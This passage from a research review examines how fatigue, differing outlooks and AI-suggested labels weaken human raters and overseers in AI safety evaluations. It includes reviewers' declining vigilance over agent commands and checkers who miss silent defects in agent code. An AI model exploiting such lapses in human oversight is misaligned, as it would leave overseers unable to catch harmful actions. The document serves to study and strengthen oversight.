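The declines are not clearest on complex items, although they should be if a shortage of working memory caused them. Raters' flagging of short tweets, among the simplest texts here, declined within 50 items. Each dialogue takes over a hundred times as long to label as one of Hata and colleagues' quick checks, yet agreement on the dialogues held steady for four weeks. The comparison is rough because the tweet study measured how often people flagged something within a session, while the dialogue study measured agreement weeks apart. Neither study would detect a rater who was exhausted by the tenth dialogue of the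 evening but had recovered by the next morning.

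## Safety judgements: misses, disagreement and the effect on results

Tweets and pictures are easier to judge than most items in a safety evaluation. People who rate an AI system's answer to someone who may be suicidal, or who check the work of an AI agent, often disagree with one another and miss serious faults. Tiredness could contribute to both problems, but few researchers report when in a session a rater made each judgement.

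### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Three psychiatrists working with Jafari and colleagues rated answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 generated 90 answers each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had generated which. They scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight scales. One scale was boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer included the model's limits and advice to seek professional help.

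The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every scale. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.27 overall, so only about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the overall figure to 0.53, which researchers usually call fair.

Raters disagreed more about some of the most dangerous subjects. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the three ratings were, was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although their figure for hallucinations is also 0.60.

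The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most that could not. Psychiatrist B wanted answers that would lead the user to seek help, and considered safe but cold answers failures. Psychiatrist C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer included an explicit statement that it came from an AI. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A had given a 4.

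Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical outlooks and that more calibration would not remove it. The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, but the scales may have caused some of the disagreement. On the boundaries scale, an answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't say it comes from an AI partly fits both descriptions. Separate scales for the disclaimer and the referral might have removed much of the gap between A and C.

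On the printed harm scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C also gave the highest harm scores, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most potential for harm. They may have misinterpreted the scores, in which case C's outlook was less uniformly strict than they suggest, or C may have read the scale backwards, in which case some of the disagreement about harm was a mistake.

Narrower questions can produce better agreement. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) trained graduate students in clinical psychology to score AI replies to counselling clients. The students recorded specific behaviour, such as whether a reply gave direct advice or changed the subject, and marked the words that justified each score. They matched the scores of three experts 79 per cent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.65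 to 0.67. The comparison favours the students because they had a workshop to resolve their disagreements between two rounds of practice, and because a neighbouring score could count as a match for six of the 20 attributes. It is also easier to agree that a reply gives advice than to agree on whether the advice is dangerous.

### Why low agreement is no measure of fatigue

Jafari and colleagues do not report how long the psychiatrists' sessions were or in what order they rated the answers. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the researchers could not check whether they would have scored the same answer differently later. The psychiatrists may well have become tired over 2,880 ratings each, but their three different outlooks could have produced the same low agreement even if they had been fully rested.

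C's ratings would also have looked suspicious to a team looking for tired raters. Someone who gives the same score to 92 per cent of answers, in random order, produces runs of about seven identical scores on average. That is several times longer than the runs that raised suspicions that the Setswana raters were on autopilot. C gave a sensible reason for the 2s, but only after finishing the ratings, so habit may also have played a part.

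Agreement can be just as low in short sessions. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were. Each person rated about 50 images and took 37 minutes on average, yet the reliability of the ratings was only 0.24. A major reason was that the researchers had favoured images on which trained raters were most evenly split. Agreement would likewise fall during a labelling campaign if the team simply moved on to more debatable items.

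Agreement can also fall because raters draw on more relevant knowledge. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 raters who were prompted to use their own experience with 44 who were not. The prompted raters gave higher harm ratings (3.12 compared with 2.78), and their labels for the same item varied more. They spent about as long on each item as the unprompted raters, so there is no sign that they rushed. Some of the extra variety may come from group size, since 20 ratings of an item will usually include more distinct answers than 15.

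To separate fatigue from these other causes, researchers need to record the time of every rating and give each rater the items in a different random order. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) came close to this with 820 short video extracts. Each rater saw them in a different random order, except that extracts from the same clip stayed in sequence, with at least six other extracts between them. In such a design, a drop in warnings near the end can't be due to the same mild items always coming last. Hidden repeats would also show whether raters still agreed with their own earlier judgements.

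### Differences between groups of raters

The DICES dataset shows how much safety ratings depend on who gives them. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For each conversation, raters answered questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The median time per conversation was two minutes, so rating all 350 at that pace would take almost twelve hours.

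Because everyone rated every conversation, differences between groups of raters can't come from differences in what they read. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree", to which the chatbot replies "Great!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. The groups are small, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate a large difference. But they also analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, and found that the effect of gender on ratings varied between ethnic groups.

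Average differences can be much smaller than in that example. For the AI-generated images, Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 55 per cent probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man, and a 57 per cent probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White one. The probabilities fell to 52 and 53 per cent when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image. Part of the difference therefore seems to come from raters' own reactions, and evaluators may reduce it by changing the question.

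A change in the mix of raters can be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. Suppose 20 White and 5 Black raters judge the lynching conversation in one shift, and 5 White and 20 Black raters judge it in another. At the rates above, 43 per cent of the first shift would call it unsafe, compared with 63 per cent of the second. The majority label would change from safe to unsafe even without any fatigue.

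Ordinary raters also differed from experts in DICES. A trust-and-safety specialist labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The raters' majority label differed from the expert label on 34 per cent of conversations. The majority said "safe" and the expert label was "unsafe" on 30 per cent, and the reverse was true on 4 per cent. If the experts labelled about half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling suggests, the majority labelled 40 per cent of those unsafe. A company that treats its own policy as correct would count the rest as misses, but some may be real disagreements about what is safe.

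Aroyo and colleagues recorded a time stamp for every response, which makes DICES a promising dataset for studying fatigue if the order of conversations varied between raters. But their quality checks could hide some of the fatigue. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and tired raters are more likely to do both. Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and checked each suspicious case by hand before excluding anyone, which should have protected some raters with honest minority views.

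### People who check the work of AI agents

Researchers can count misses more reliably when the item is a computer program, because they can decide in advance what the program should do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed a test, and one with a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the requirements. For example, a program for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds.

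People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. Their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, but their average confidence hardly changed, going from 4.2 to 4.1 out of 5. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. An evaluator therefore can't rely on raters to feel less sure when they miss more defects. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was slightly more useful, since the average answer was 4.1 when people fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not.

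The improvement is the opposite of what fatigue would produce, but it doesn't show that people weren't getting tired. They had practised and, between the rounds, seen how their first three programs performed, which could have outweighed any fatigue. They ran extra checks about as often in the second round as in the first, but chose better ones.

The 43 failures also show where checking broke down:

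| What people did | Defects left in place |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Noticed the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Overloaded working memory could explain why five people misread the evidence. It might also explain why so many made only general checks, since inventing a good test requires thinking about the requirement, the code and an example at once. As cognitive load theory would predict, advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects than beginners (57 per cent against 17 per cent), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. But satisficing explains the general checks equally well. People spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8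 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, and one said in an interview that the tasks did not feel important enough for more effort.

Expectations may also affect whether people fix defects. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a single correct program was enough to make people less suspicious, much as raters become less willing to report targets when they are rare.

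Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that human reviewers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent later. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say people have "approval fatigue" when they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that an overseer has to keep track of an agent's goal, plan, current state and earlier actions, and that existing screens do not help with this load on working memory.

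That is a good description of high element interactivity, but it applies to only part of the job. Most requests for permission are routine, and someone who has approved a hundred of them may approve the next out of habit, without strain on memory. Mitchell and colleagues based their argument on earlier research and did not test which of these problems causes more errors. They also warn of a feedback loop in which training on human feedback reinforces poor oversight.

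### Distress from harmful material

Some safety raters spend their sessions reading descriptions of abuse or suicide. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) cites reports from 2023 in which people who labelled material for ChatGPT or social networks raised concerns about mental trauma. The paper uses datasets of rated comments from sites such as YouTube and 4chan, and notes that the datasets' creators reported no such concerns. That is weak reassurance, because raters may not tell the people who pay them that they are distressed. Reports of trauma are a reason to protect raters and moderators, but they don't show how distress affects labels.

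Raters' own accounts of their concentration are only slightly more informative. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), raters labelled 3,000 Bengali memes over three months. During calibration, they said that after 40 to 50 memes in a day they became less attentive and had more trouble with fine distinctions, particularly over sarcasm and offensiveness. Sarcasm is hard to judge but seldom distressing, so difficulty explains the trouble with both better than distress does. These accounts are also impressions, unsupported by a measured fall in accuracy.

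Cognitive load theory doesn't obviously account for distress. A photograph of an injury can be more distressing than a tax form but have fewer interacting elements. One way to extend the theory is to count intrusive thoughts as elements. If a rater can hold 10 elements and memories of the last image take up 2, an item with 9 no longer fits, while one with 3 still does. The thoughts would act as extraneous load because they don't help with the judgement. But they come from the material, so redesigning the screen could remove only some of them.

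Distress can also change a rater's labels without using up working memory. A rater may skim a graphic passage to avoid the details and miss the sentence that breaks the policy. Another may become numb and stop flagging milder cases, or become more alarmed and flag too many. These reactions might last for weeks, whereas the depletion that cognitive load theory proposes should end after a rest.

A team could compare these explanations by placing the distressing items already in its work at random points in each session and checking how raters judge the neutral items that follow. This would not expose anyone to more distressing items. Intrusive thoughts should reduce d-prime on complex neutral items and have little effect on simple ones. Avoidance should cause misses on the distressing items themselves, however simple they are. Numbness should raise the threshold for flagging similar items without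 reducing d-prime.

The team would also have to record which items raters skip. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to view or skip it, which is a humane way to limit exposure. But if raters in a safety evaluation skip the worst images most often, the remaining ratings will make the image generator look safer than it is.

### How missed violations change the result

Whatever causes the misses, their effect on a measured violation rate follows from a short formula:

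observed rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's responses are violations, and that raters wrongly flag 2 per cent of acceptable responses throughout the session. Their hit rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent:

Early: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.4 per cent

Late: 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 5.4 per cent

If the raters judged one model early and an equally safe model late, the model judged late would appear to produce about a sixth fewer violations. Even a less safe model could look safer if it were judged late. With a true violation rate of 6 per cent, it would score 6.1 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the model judged early.

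The late figure of 5.4 per cent is closer to the true rate of 5 per cent than the early one, but only because missed violations offset more of the false alarms. About 35 per cent of the late flags are wrong, compared with 30 per cent of the early ones, so a measured rate close to the true rate is not evidence that the labels are correct.

The distortion grows if raters also become stricter about what they flag. If the false-alarm rate also fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the late figure would be 4.5 per cent, an apparent improvement of almost a third. The breast-screening readers showed a similar fall in false alarms.

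More data does not solve the problem. If raters judge 1,000 responses from each model, the gap between 6.4 and 5.4 per cent is about as large as its standard error, and a careful analyst would dismiss it as chance. With 10,000 responses from each, the gap is three times its standard error, and the analyst would probably report a real difference in safety.

An evaluator who knows the raters' error rates can turn the formula round:

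true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

With the late hit rate of 70 per cent, this gives (0.054 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 5 per cent, which is correct. But an evaluator who measured the hit rate only at the start of the session would use 90 per cent and get 3.9 per cent. Planted violations therefore need to appear throughout the session.

### Why majority voting leaves most of the loss

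Evaluators often give each item to three raters and use the majority label. This corrects occasional slips, but it does little when all three raters are tired. If each catches a violation with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that at least two catch it is

3h² − 2h³.

This gives 97 per cent when h is 0.90 and 78 per cent when h is 0.70. The majority catches more violations than a single rater at both times, but its detection rate falls by 19 percentage points over the session, almost as much as the single rater's 20. Voting also removes nearly all the false alarms, so the measured rate falls from 5.0 to 4.0 per cent over the session, a larger proportional fall than with one rater.

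Real raters' errors are not independent, because some violations are harder for everyone. Say that half the violations are obvious and half are subtle. Early in the session, each rater catches 98 per cent of the obvious ones and 82 per cent of the subtle ones. Late in the session, the figures are 95 and 45 per cent. The average hit rate is still 90 per cent early and 70 per cent late, but voting now helps much less:

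| Who decides | Violations caught early | Violations caught late |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 90% | 70% |
| Majority of three, all violations equally hard | 97% | 78% |
| Majority of three, half obvious and half subtle | 96% | 71% |

Late in the session, most raters miss a typical subtle violation, so a majority vote is wrong about it more often than a single rater is.

Agreement between raters is a poor indicator of these misses. If all violations are equally hard, three early raters give the same label to 93 per cent of items and three late raters to 91 per cent. Agreement stays high because nearly all the items are acceptable and the raters still pass most of those.

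Sending every item that any of the three raters flags to a further reviewer would catch more of the violations. If the raters' errors are independent, at least one late rater would flag 97 per cent of violations. However, the reviewer would also receive nearly 6 per cent of the acceptable items, and the reviewer can get tired too.

Evaluators can also make sure that the three raters do not all see the same item late in their sessions, as the English breast-screening trial did with its two readers. If one rater sees the item early, one in the middle and one late, with hit rates of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, the majority catches about 90 per cent of violations. Each rater still gets worse during the session, but no model gains an advantage from being rated last.

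## Trials of breaks, varied work, feedback and AI assistance

Staggering the raters stops one model from gaining an advantage, but tired raters still miss violations. To reduce the misses, a team has to change the work, for example by adding breaks or suggesting labels. Trials of such remedies also test the explanations for the decline, because the explanations predict different results:

| Remedy | Overloaded or depleted working memory | Monotony | Satisficing |
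|---|---|---|---|
| Rest break | Recovery, mainly on complex items | Recovery, mainly on simple items | Little change |
| Brief diversion | Little change unless it is restful | Recovery | Little change |
| Easy items first | Fewer errors while raters learn | Little change | Little change |
| Feedback on accuracy | Perhaps a higher level, but the same decline | Slower decline | Little change unless errors have a cost |
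| Suggested labels | Fewer errors | More lapses, with less to do | Raters accept wrong suggestions |

### Short breaks

Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, combined experiments on breaks of up to 10 minutes, with 22 samples and 2,335 people. They cite cognitive load theory as one reason to expect a benefit, since a break could relieve an overloaded working memory. Positive numbers in the table favour the break:

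| Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More energy | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Less fatigue | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Performance, all tasks | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Performance after cognitive tasks | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 |
| Performance after creative tasks | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Performance after clerical tasks | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.12 |

People felt better after a break but did not reliably perform better. A rater may therefore be right that a break made them less tired, yet still miss as many violations.

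Performance improved least after breaks from the most demanding work, which is the opposite of what depletion predicts. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovery from such work takes more than 10 minutes, and longer breaks were associated with larger gains. But three of the experiments on cognitive tasks used breaks of only 8 to 10 seconds, so the effects of task type and break length are hard to separate. In 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also had some kind of break, which would hide any benefit of stopping work. The clerical result comes from only two studies.

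The evidence for longer breaks is weaker than their popularity suggests. The pupils whose working memory seemed to recover had slept overnight, and breast-screening readers did not find more cancers after breaks of 20 minutes or more.

### Comics and games between tasks

A diversion can relieve boredom without giving much rest. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 270 submissions, 30 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Some people worked without breaks, some occasionally got a comic to read, and some got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. Everyone could stop whenever they liked. Converting the regression coefficients gives the amount of work people did, compared with those who had no breaks:

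| Task | Comic | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |
| Matching database entries | 2.8 times | 1.3 times (not significant) |
| Identifying what an image shows | 1.5 times (not significant) | 0.5 times |

If monotony were the explanation, the game should have helped most with the images, which needed only quick yes-or-no judgements, but it drove people away from that task. One reason may be that a game takes up a larger share of someone's time when each judgement is very short.

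In the experiment, accuracy on items with known answers did not change significantly. That comparison is confounded, because the breaks kept people working who would otherwise have left. If those people were tired or careless, they would have lowered average accuracy and hidden a real benefit.

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a later experiment by Dai and others with similar results. Games and cartoons kept people working longer and made them faster without changing the quality of their work, and they seemed to help more on complex tasks. Hata and colleagues also concluded that keeping workers longer increases the amount of work done but not its quality. Diversions may therefore help a team that is losing raters, but they have not made labels more accurate.

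### Changing the order of the work

Mixing different kinds of items should reduce boredom, but it also makes raters switch between rules. In experiments on short writing tasks, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (*Chain Reactions*, 2016) found that people did simple tasks faster after another task of the same type, and that task order affected how demanding they found the complex tasks. *Diminished control in crowdsourcing* (2016) found signs that online workers did worse the more often they switched to other activities. Both results suggest that variety can hurt performance, but neither study measured whether it keeps raters accurate in the third hour.

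Another option is to start with easy items. Cognitive load theory favours this because raters can combine the rules into a schema before they meet a complex item. Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021) tested it in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*. Their 40 volunteers produced 2,400 labels by matching tweets about COVID-19 to the misconception each expressed. Those who saw the tweets in an order based on estimated difficulty took significantly less time, and the quality of their labels remained high.

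That is a gain in speed, but the difficulty estimates would miss much of what makes safety items hard. Lee and colleagues considered measures such as sentence length, readability, and how well a language model predicts the text. The carer's ambiguous remark about the father not waking up would score as easy on all of these.

An easy-to-hard order also puts the hardest items last, when raters are most tired. If accuracy then falls, nobody can tell whether difficulty or fatigue caused it. Easy items may also be milder, and in an earlier experiment raters were much more likely to call a moderately hateful tweet hate speech after seeing mild ones. Starting with easy items therefore makes sense in training, but an evaluation needs a random order.

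### Feedback on accuracy

If a vigilance task depletes some resource, telling people their scores should not restore it. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* tests this prediction. People watched for a 0 among Ds and backward Ds, with a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During each pause, some saw an accuracy score and others saw only a countdown, so both groups had the same rest.

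In the first experiment, with 595 students, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations over nine minutes without feedback and hardly at all with it. In the 18-minute experiment, described earlier, sensitivity also fell less with feedback. These results are evidence against depletion as the main cause of the decline, though part of the effect in the first experiment came from a jump in performance after students saw their first score. With the first block of characters excluded from the analysis, feedback still slowed the decline, but the effect size dropped from 0.48 to 0.19.

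The third experiment found no benefit from feedback among 281 students at a more selective university, who did better on the task than earlier participants even without it. An analysis suggested that feedback mainly helps people who score lower on reasoning tests, but the analysis was unplanned and the setting also differed from the earlier experiments. Skilled raters might gain as little from feedback as these students did.

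The paper also describes a study in which soldiers practised with feedback to detect explosive devices. They later did better than others on a test without feedback, although their performance still declined during the test. A labelling team could give feedback in training and omit it from the evaluation. When targets are rare, feedback after every item makes people more inclined to report that nothing is there, and omitting it from the evaluation would avoid this side effect.

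Feedback on complex work is harder to study. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote test conversations for AI systems that look up documents before answering, and corrected the systems' answers. One group was seven people at IBM who could talk to the researchers directly. The other was forty people at an outside company who received feedback only through an intermediary. Reviewers later accepted 87 per cent of the IBM group's conversations and 69 per cent of the outside group's.

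The two groups had done similar work in a pilot, before the researchers asked both for harder questions. A question that forces the writer to correct the AI's answer is a sign of difficulty:

| Average per conversation | Direct feedback: pilot | Direct feedback: later | Through intermediary: pilot | Through intermediary: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Answers corrected | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
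| Share corrected | 41% | 92% | 28% | 71% |

Both groups corrected a larger share of answers than before, with gains of 51 and 43 percentage points. The clearest difference between them is that the IBM group began to write longer conversations. The later figures for the outside group leave out 309 of its 800 conversations, which its own company had already rejected, so they make that group look better than it was.

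The direct feedback may not have caused the difference. IBM paid its own group by the hour, while the outside group earned a fixed amount per accepted conversation, which rewards finishing quickly. The IBM group also had more experience, and its members reviewed the conversations from both groups. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. The study also concerns writing over many months, so it provides little evidence about decline within a single rating session.

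### Planted items with known answers

Planted items work better for safety labels than for long, open-ended conversations, because experts can settle the right label in advance. They measure raters' hit and false-alarm rates, and may discourage satisficing if raters know someone is checking. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) argues for making such items visible to workers. Visible items can help train raters, but hidden ones are better for measurement because raters may take more care over an item they recognise as a test.

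Planting violations also makes them more common in the sample. If 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, adding 50 planted violations raises the harmful share from 1 to 5.7 per cent. Research on rare targets suggests that raters would then flag more readily, catching more real violations but also raising more false alarms. The team therefore also has to plant acceptable items to measure and correct for the false alarms.

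The resulting hit rate applies only while the planted items stay in the sequence. If the team mixes two models' responses and the planted items in one random sequence, raters will expect the same share of violations from each model.

### Suggested labels

An AI system can also propose a label for the rater to accept or change. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with AI suggestions and five without. The suggestions cut the average time by 23 per cent, from 190 to 146 seconds.

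Agreement between pairs of raters rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly helped raters place the start and end of each event, because raters placed those boundaries closer together while the variety of labels hardly changed. Raters left only 24 per cent of the suggestions unchanged.

Two details of the measures weaken this interpretation. The agreement score divides each video into 25-second pieces, and raters moved the suggested boundaries by an average of only 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. Such small changes seldom affect which label covers most of a piece, so better timing is unlikely to explain the whole rise in agreement. The measure of variety counts how often each label appears, but not where, so disagreement could disappear without changing the score. For example, if two raters each call half of a video abnormal,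 the score is the same whether they choose the same half or opposite halves. Raters also never deleted suggested events, although they often split, merged or relabelled them.

The evidence of bias is clearer for text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with 410 people and more than 7,000 labels, that tested suggestions from language models on subjective tasks. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label. This significantly changed the mix of labels and made language models appear more accurate when scored against them.

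The same shortcut can lower load and bias the judgement. Without a suggestion, a rater labelling the earlier conversation, in which a carer asks about a dangerous dose, has to work through the rules. A rater who sees the suggestion "safe" can instead look for a reason to agree, notice that the user is a carer, and stop before considering the hint of harm. This uses fewer elements of working memory but leads the rater to the wrong answer. Satisficing adds to the problem when accepting the suggestion takes one click and correcting it takes several.

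Suppose an AI system catches 80 of 100 violations, and raters working alone catch 80 per cent of any kind. With suggestions, they catch 95 per cent of the violations that the AI flags but only 40 per cent of those it misses:

| Violations that raters catch | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 80 the AI flags | 64 | 76 |
| Of the 20 the AI misses | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 84 |
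| The AI's apparent hit rate | 80% (64 of 80) | 90% (76 of 84) |

With the AI's suggestions, the raters catch more violations overall but only half as many of the ones the AI misses. The AI's apparent hit rate rises by 10 points, although the AI has not improved. A team that uses people to check an LLM judge should therefore collect their labels before showing them the judge's.

### A trial with real safety ratings

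None of these trials involved rating the safety of AI outputs. The experiment on COVID-19 misconceptions and the study of abnormal events in videos are the closest in subject. The evidence on breaks comes from office work, mental tests and online tasks, and the controlled evidence on feedback comes from a task in which people watched for a character on a screen.

Simulations cannot fill the gap either. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that a system makes fewer labelling errors if it accounts for raters' mood and fatigue when choosing who labels each item. But the study simulated the raters and assumed that fatigue reduced their performance by 2 or 4 per cent. A team still needs to find out whether real raters decline by that much.

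A team could run such a trial with 100 raters, each working two three-hour sessions a week apart. Each session would include 90 conversations, at two minutes each. Thirty of these would have known answers, half of them violations and half acceptable near misses, with five of each in every hour. Half of the conversations would be simple and half complex, and software would randomize their order separately for each rater. Raters would train on a similar mix, see no suggested labels, and be paid for the full session so that tired people have no reason to leave early.

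Each session would include one 15-minute break. The break would come after the first hour in one session, chosen at random, and after the second hour in the other. Raters would not know in advance when it would come. The team could then compare rested and unrested raters in the second hour who had done the same amount of work.

Raters would label 12 of the 20 ordinary conversations from the first hour of the first session again in the second session, six in its first half-hour and six in its last. They would have had a week to forget all 12. If they repeat their original label less often for the late six, something about the session has changed their judgement. If raters repeat 80 per cent of their labels when fresh, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 73 per cent.

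For the conversations with known answers, the main analysis would fit this model:

z(chance of a flag) = a + bV + cT + dVT + eR + fVR + rater + item

Here z is the function used to calculate d-prime. V is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable item, T is the number of hours worked, and R is 1 once the rater has had the break. The last two terms account for strict raters and difficult items, much as in Gutiérrez and colleagues' analysis of labelling times. Adding a term for the second session would account for practice.

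Before the break, the threshold is −(a + cT) and d-prime is b + dT, so c shows whether raters become stricter or more lenient, and d is the hourly change in d-prime. The gain in d-prime after a break is f. If b is 2.1 and d is −0.15, the d-prime of a rater who took no break would fall from 2.1 to 1.8 in two hours.

The team would fit the model separately to simple and complex items. Depletion predicts a negative d and a positive f mainly on complex items, while monotony predicts them mainly on simple ones. If only c changes, a reminder of the policy may be enough. If d is negative but the break has no effect, the break may be too short or the raters may be holding back effort. Offering a bonus to a random half of the raters near the end could reveal whether they are holding back.

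The decline may not be steady. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* reports that performance on simple detection tasks falls mostly in the first 20 minutes and then levels off, so the team should also compare that period with the rest of the session. The team should not use the results to grade individuals. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a decline may be easier to see in a group than in one person. Here, the standard error of one rater's change in d-prime between the first and third hours would be about 1, larger than any likely decline.

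The group results would be much more precise. With a hit rate near 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate near 10 per cent, a trial of 100 raters would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in d-prime of about 0.3 between the first and third hours. For the same chance of detection, the break would have to improve d-prime by about 0.4, and the declines on simple and complex items would have to differ by nearly 0.6. Detecting effects half as large would take 400 raters and 2,400 hours of rating.
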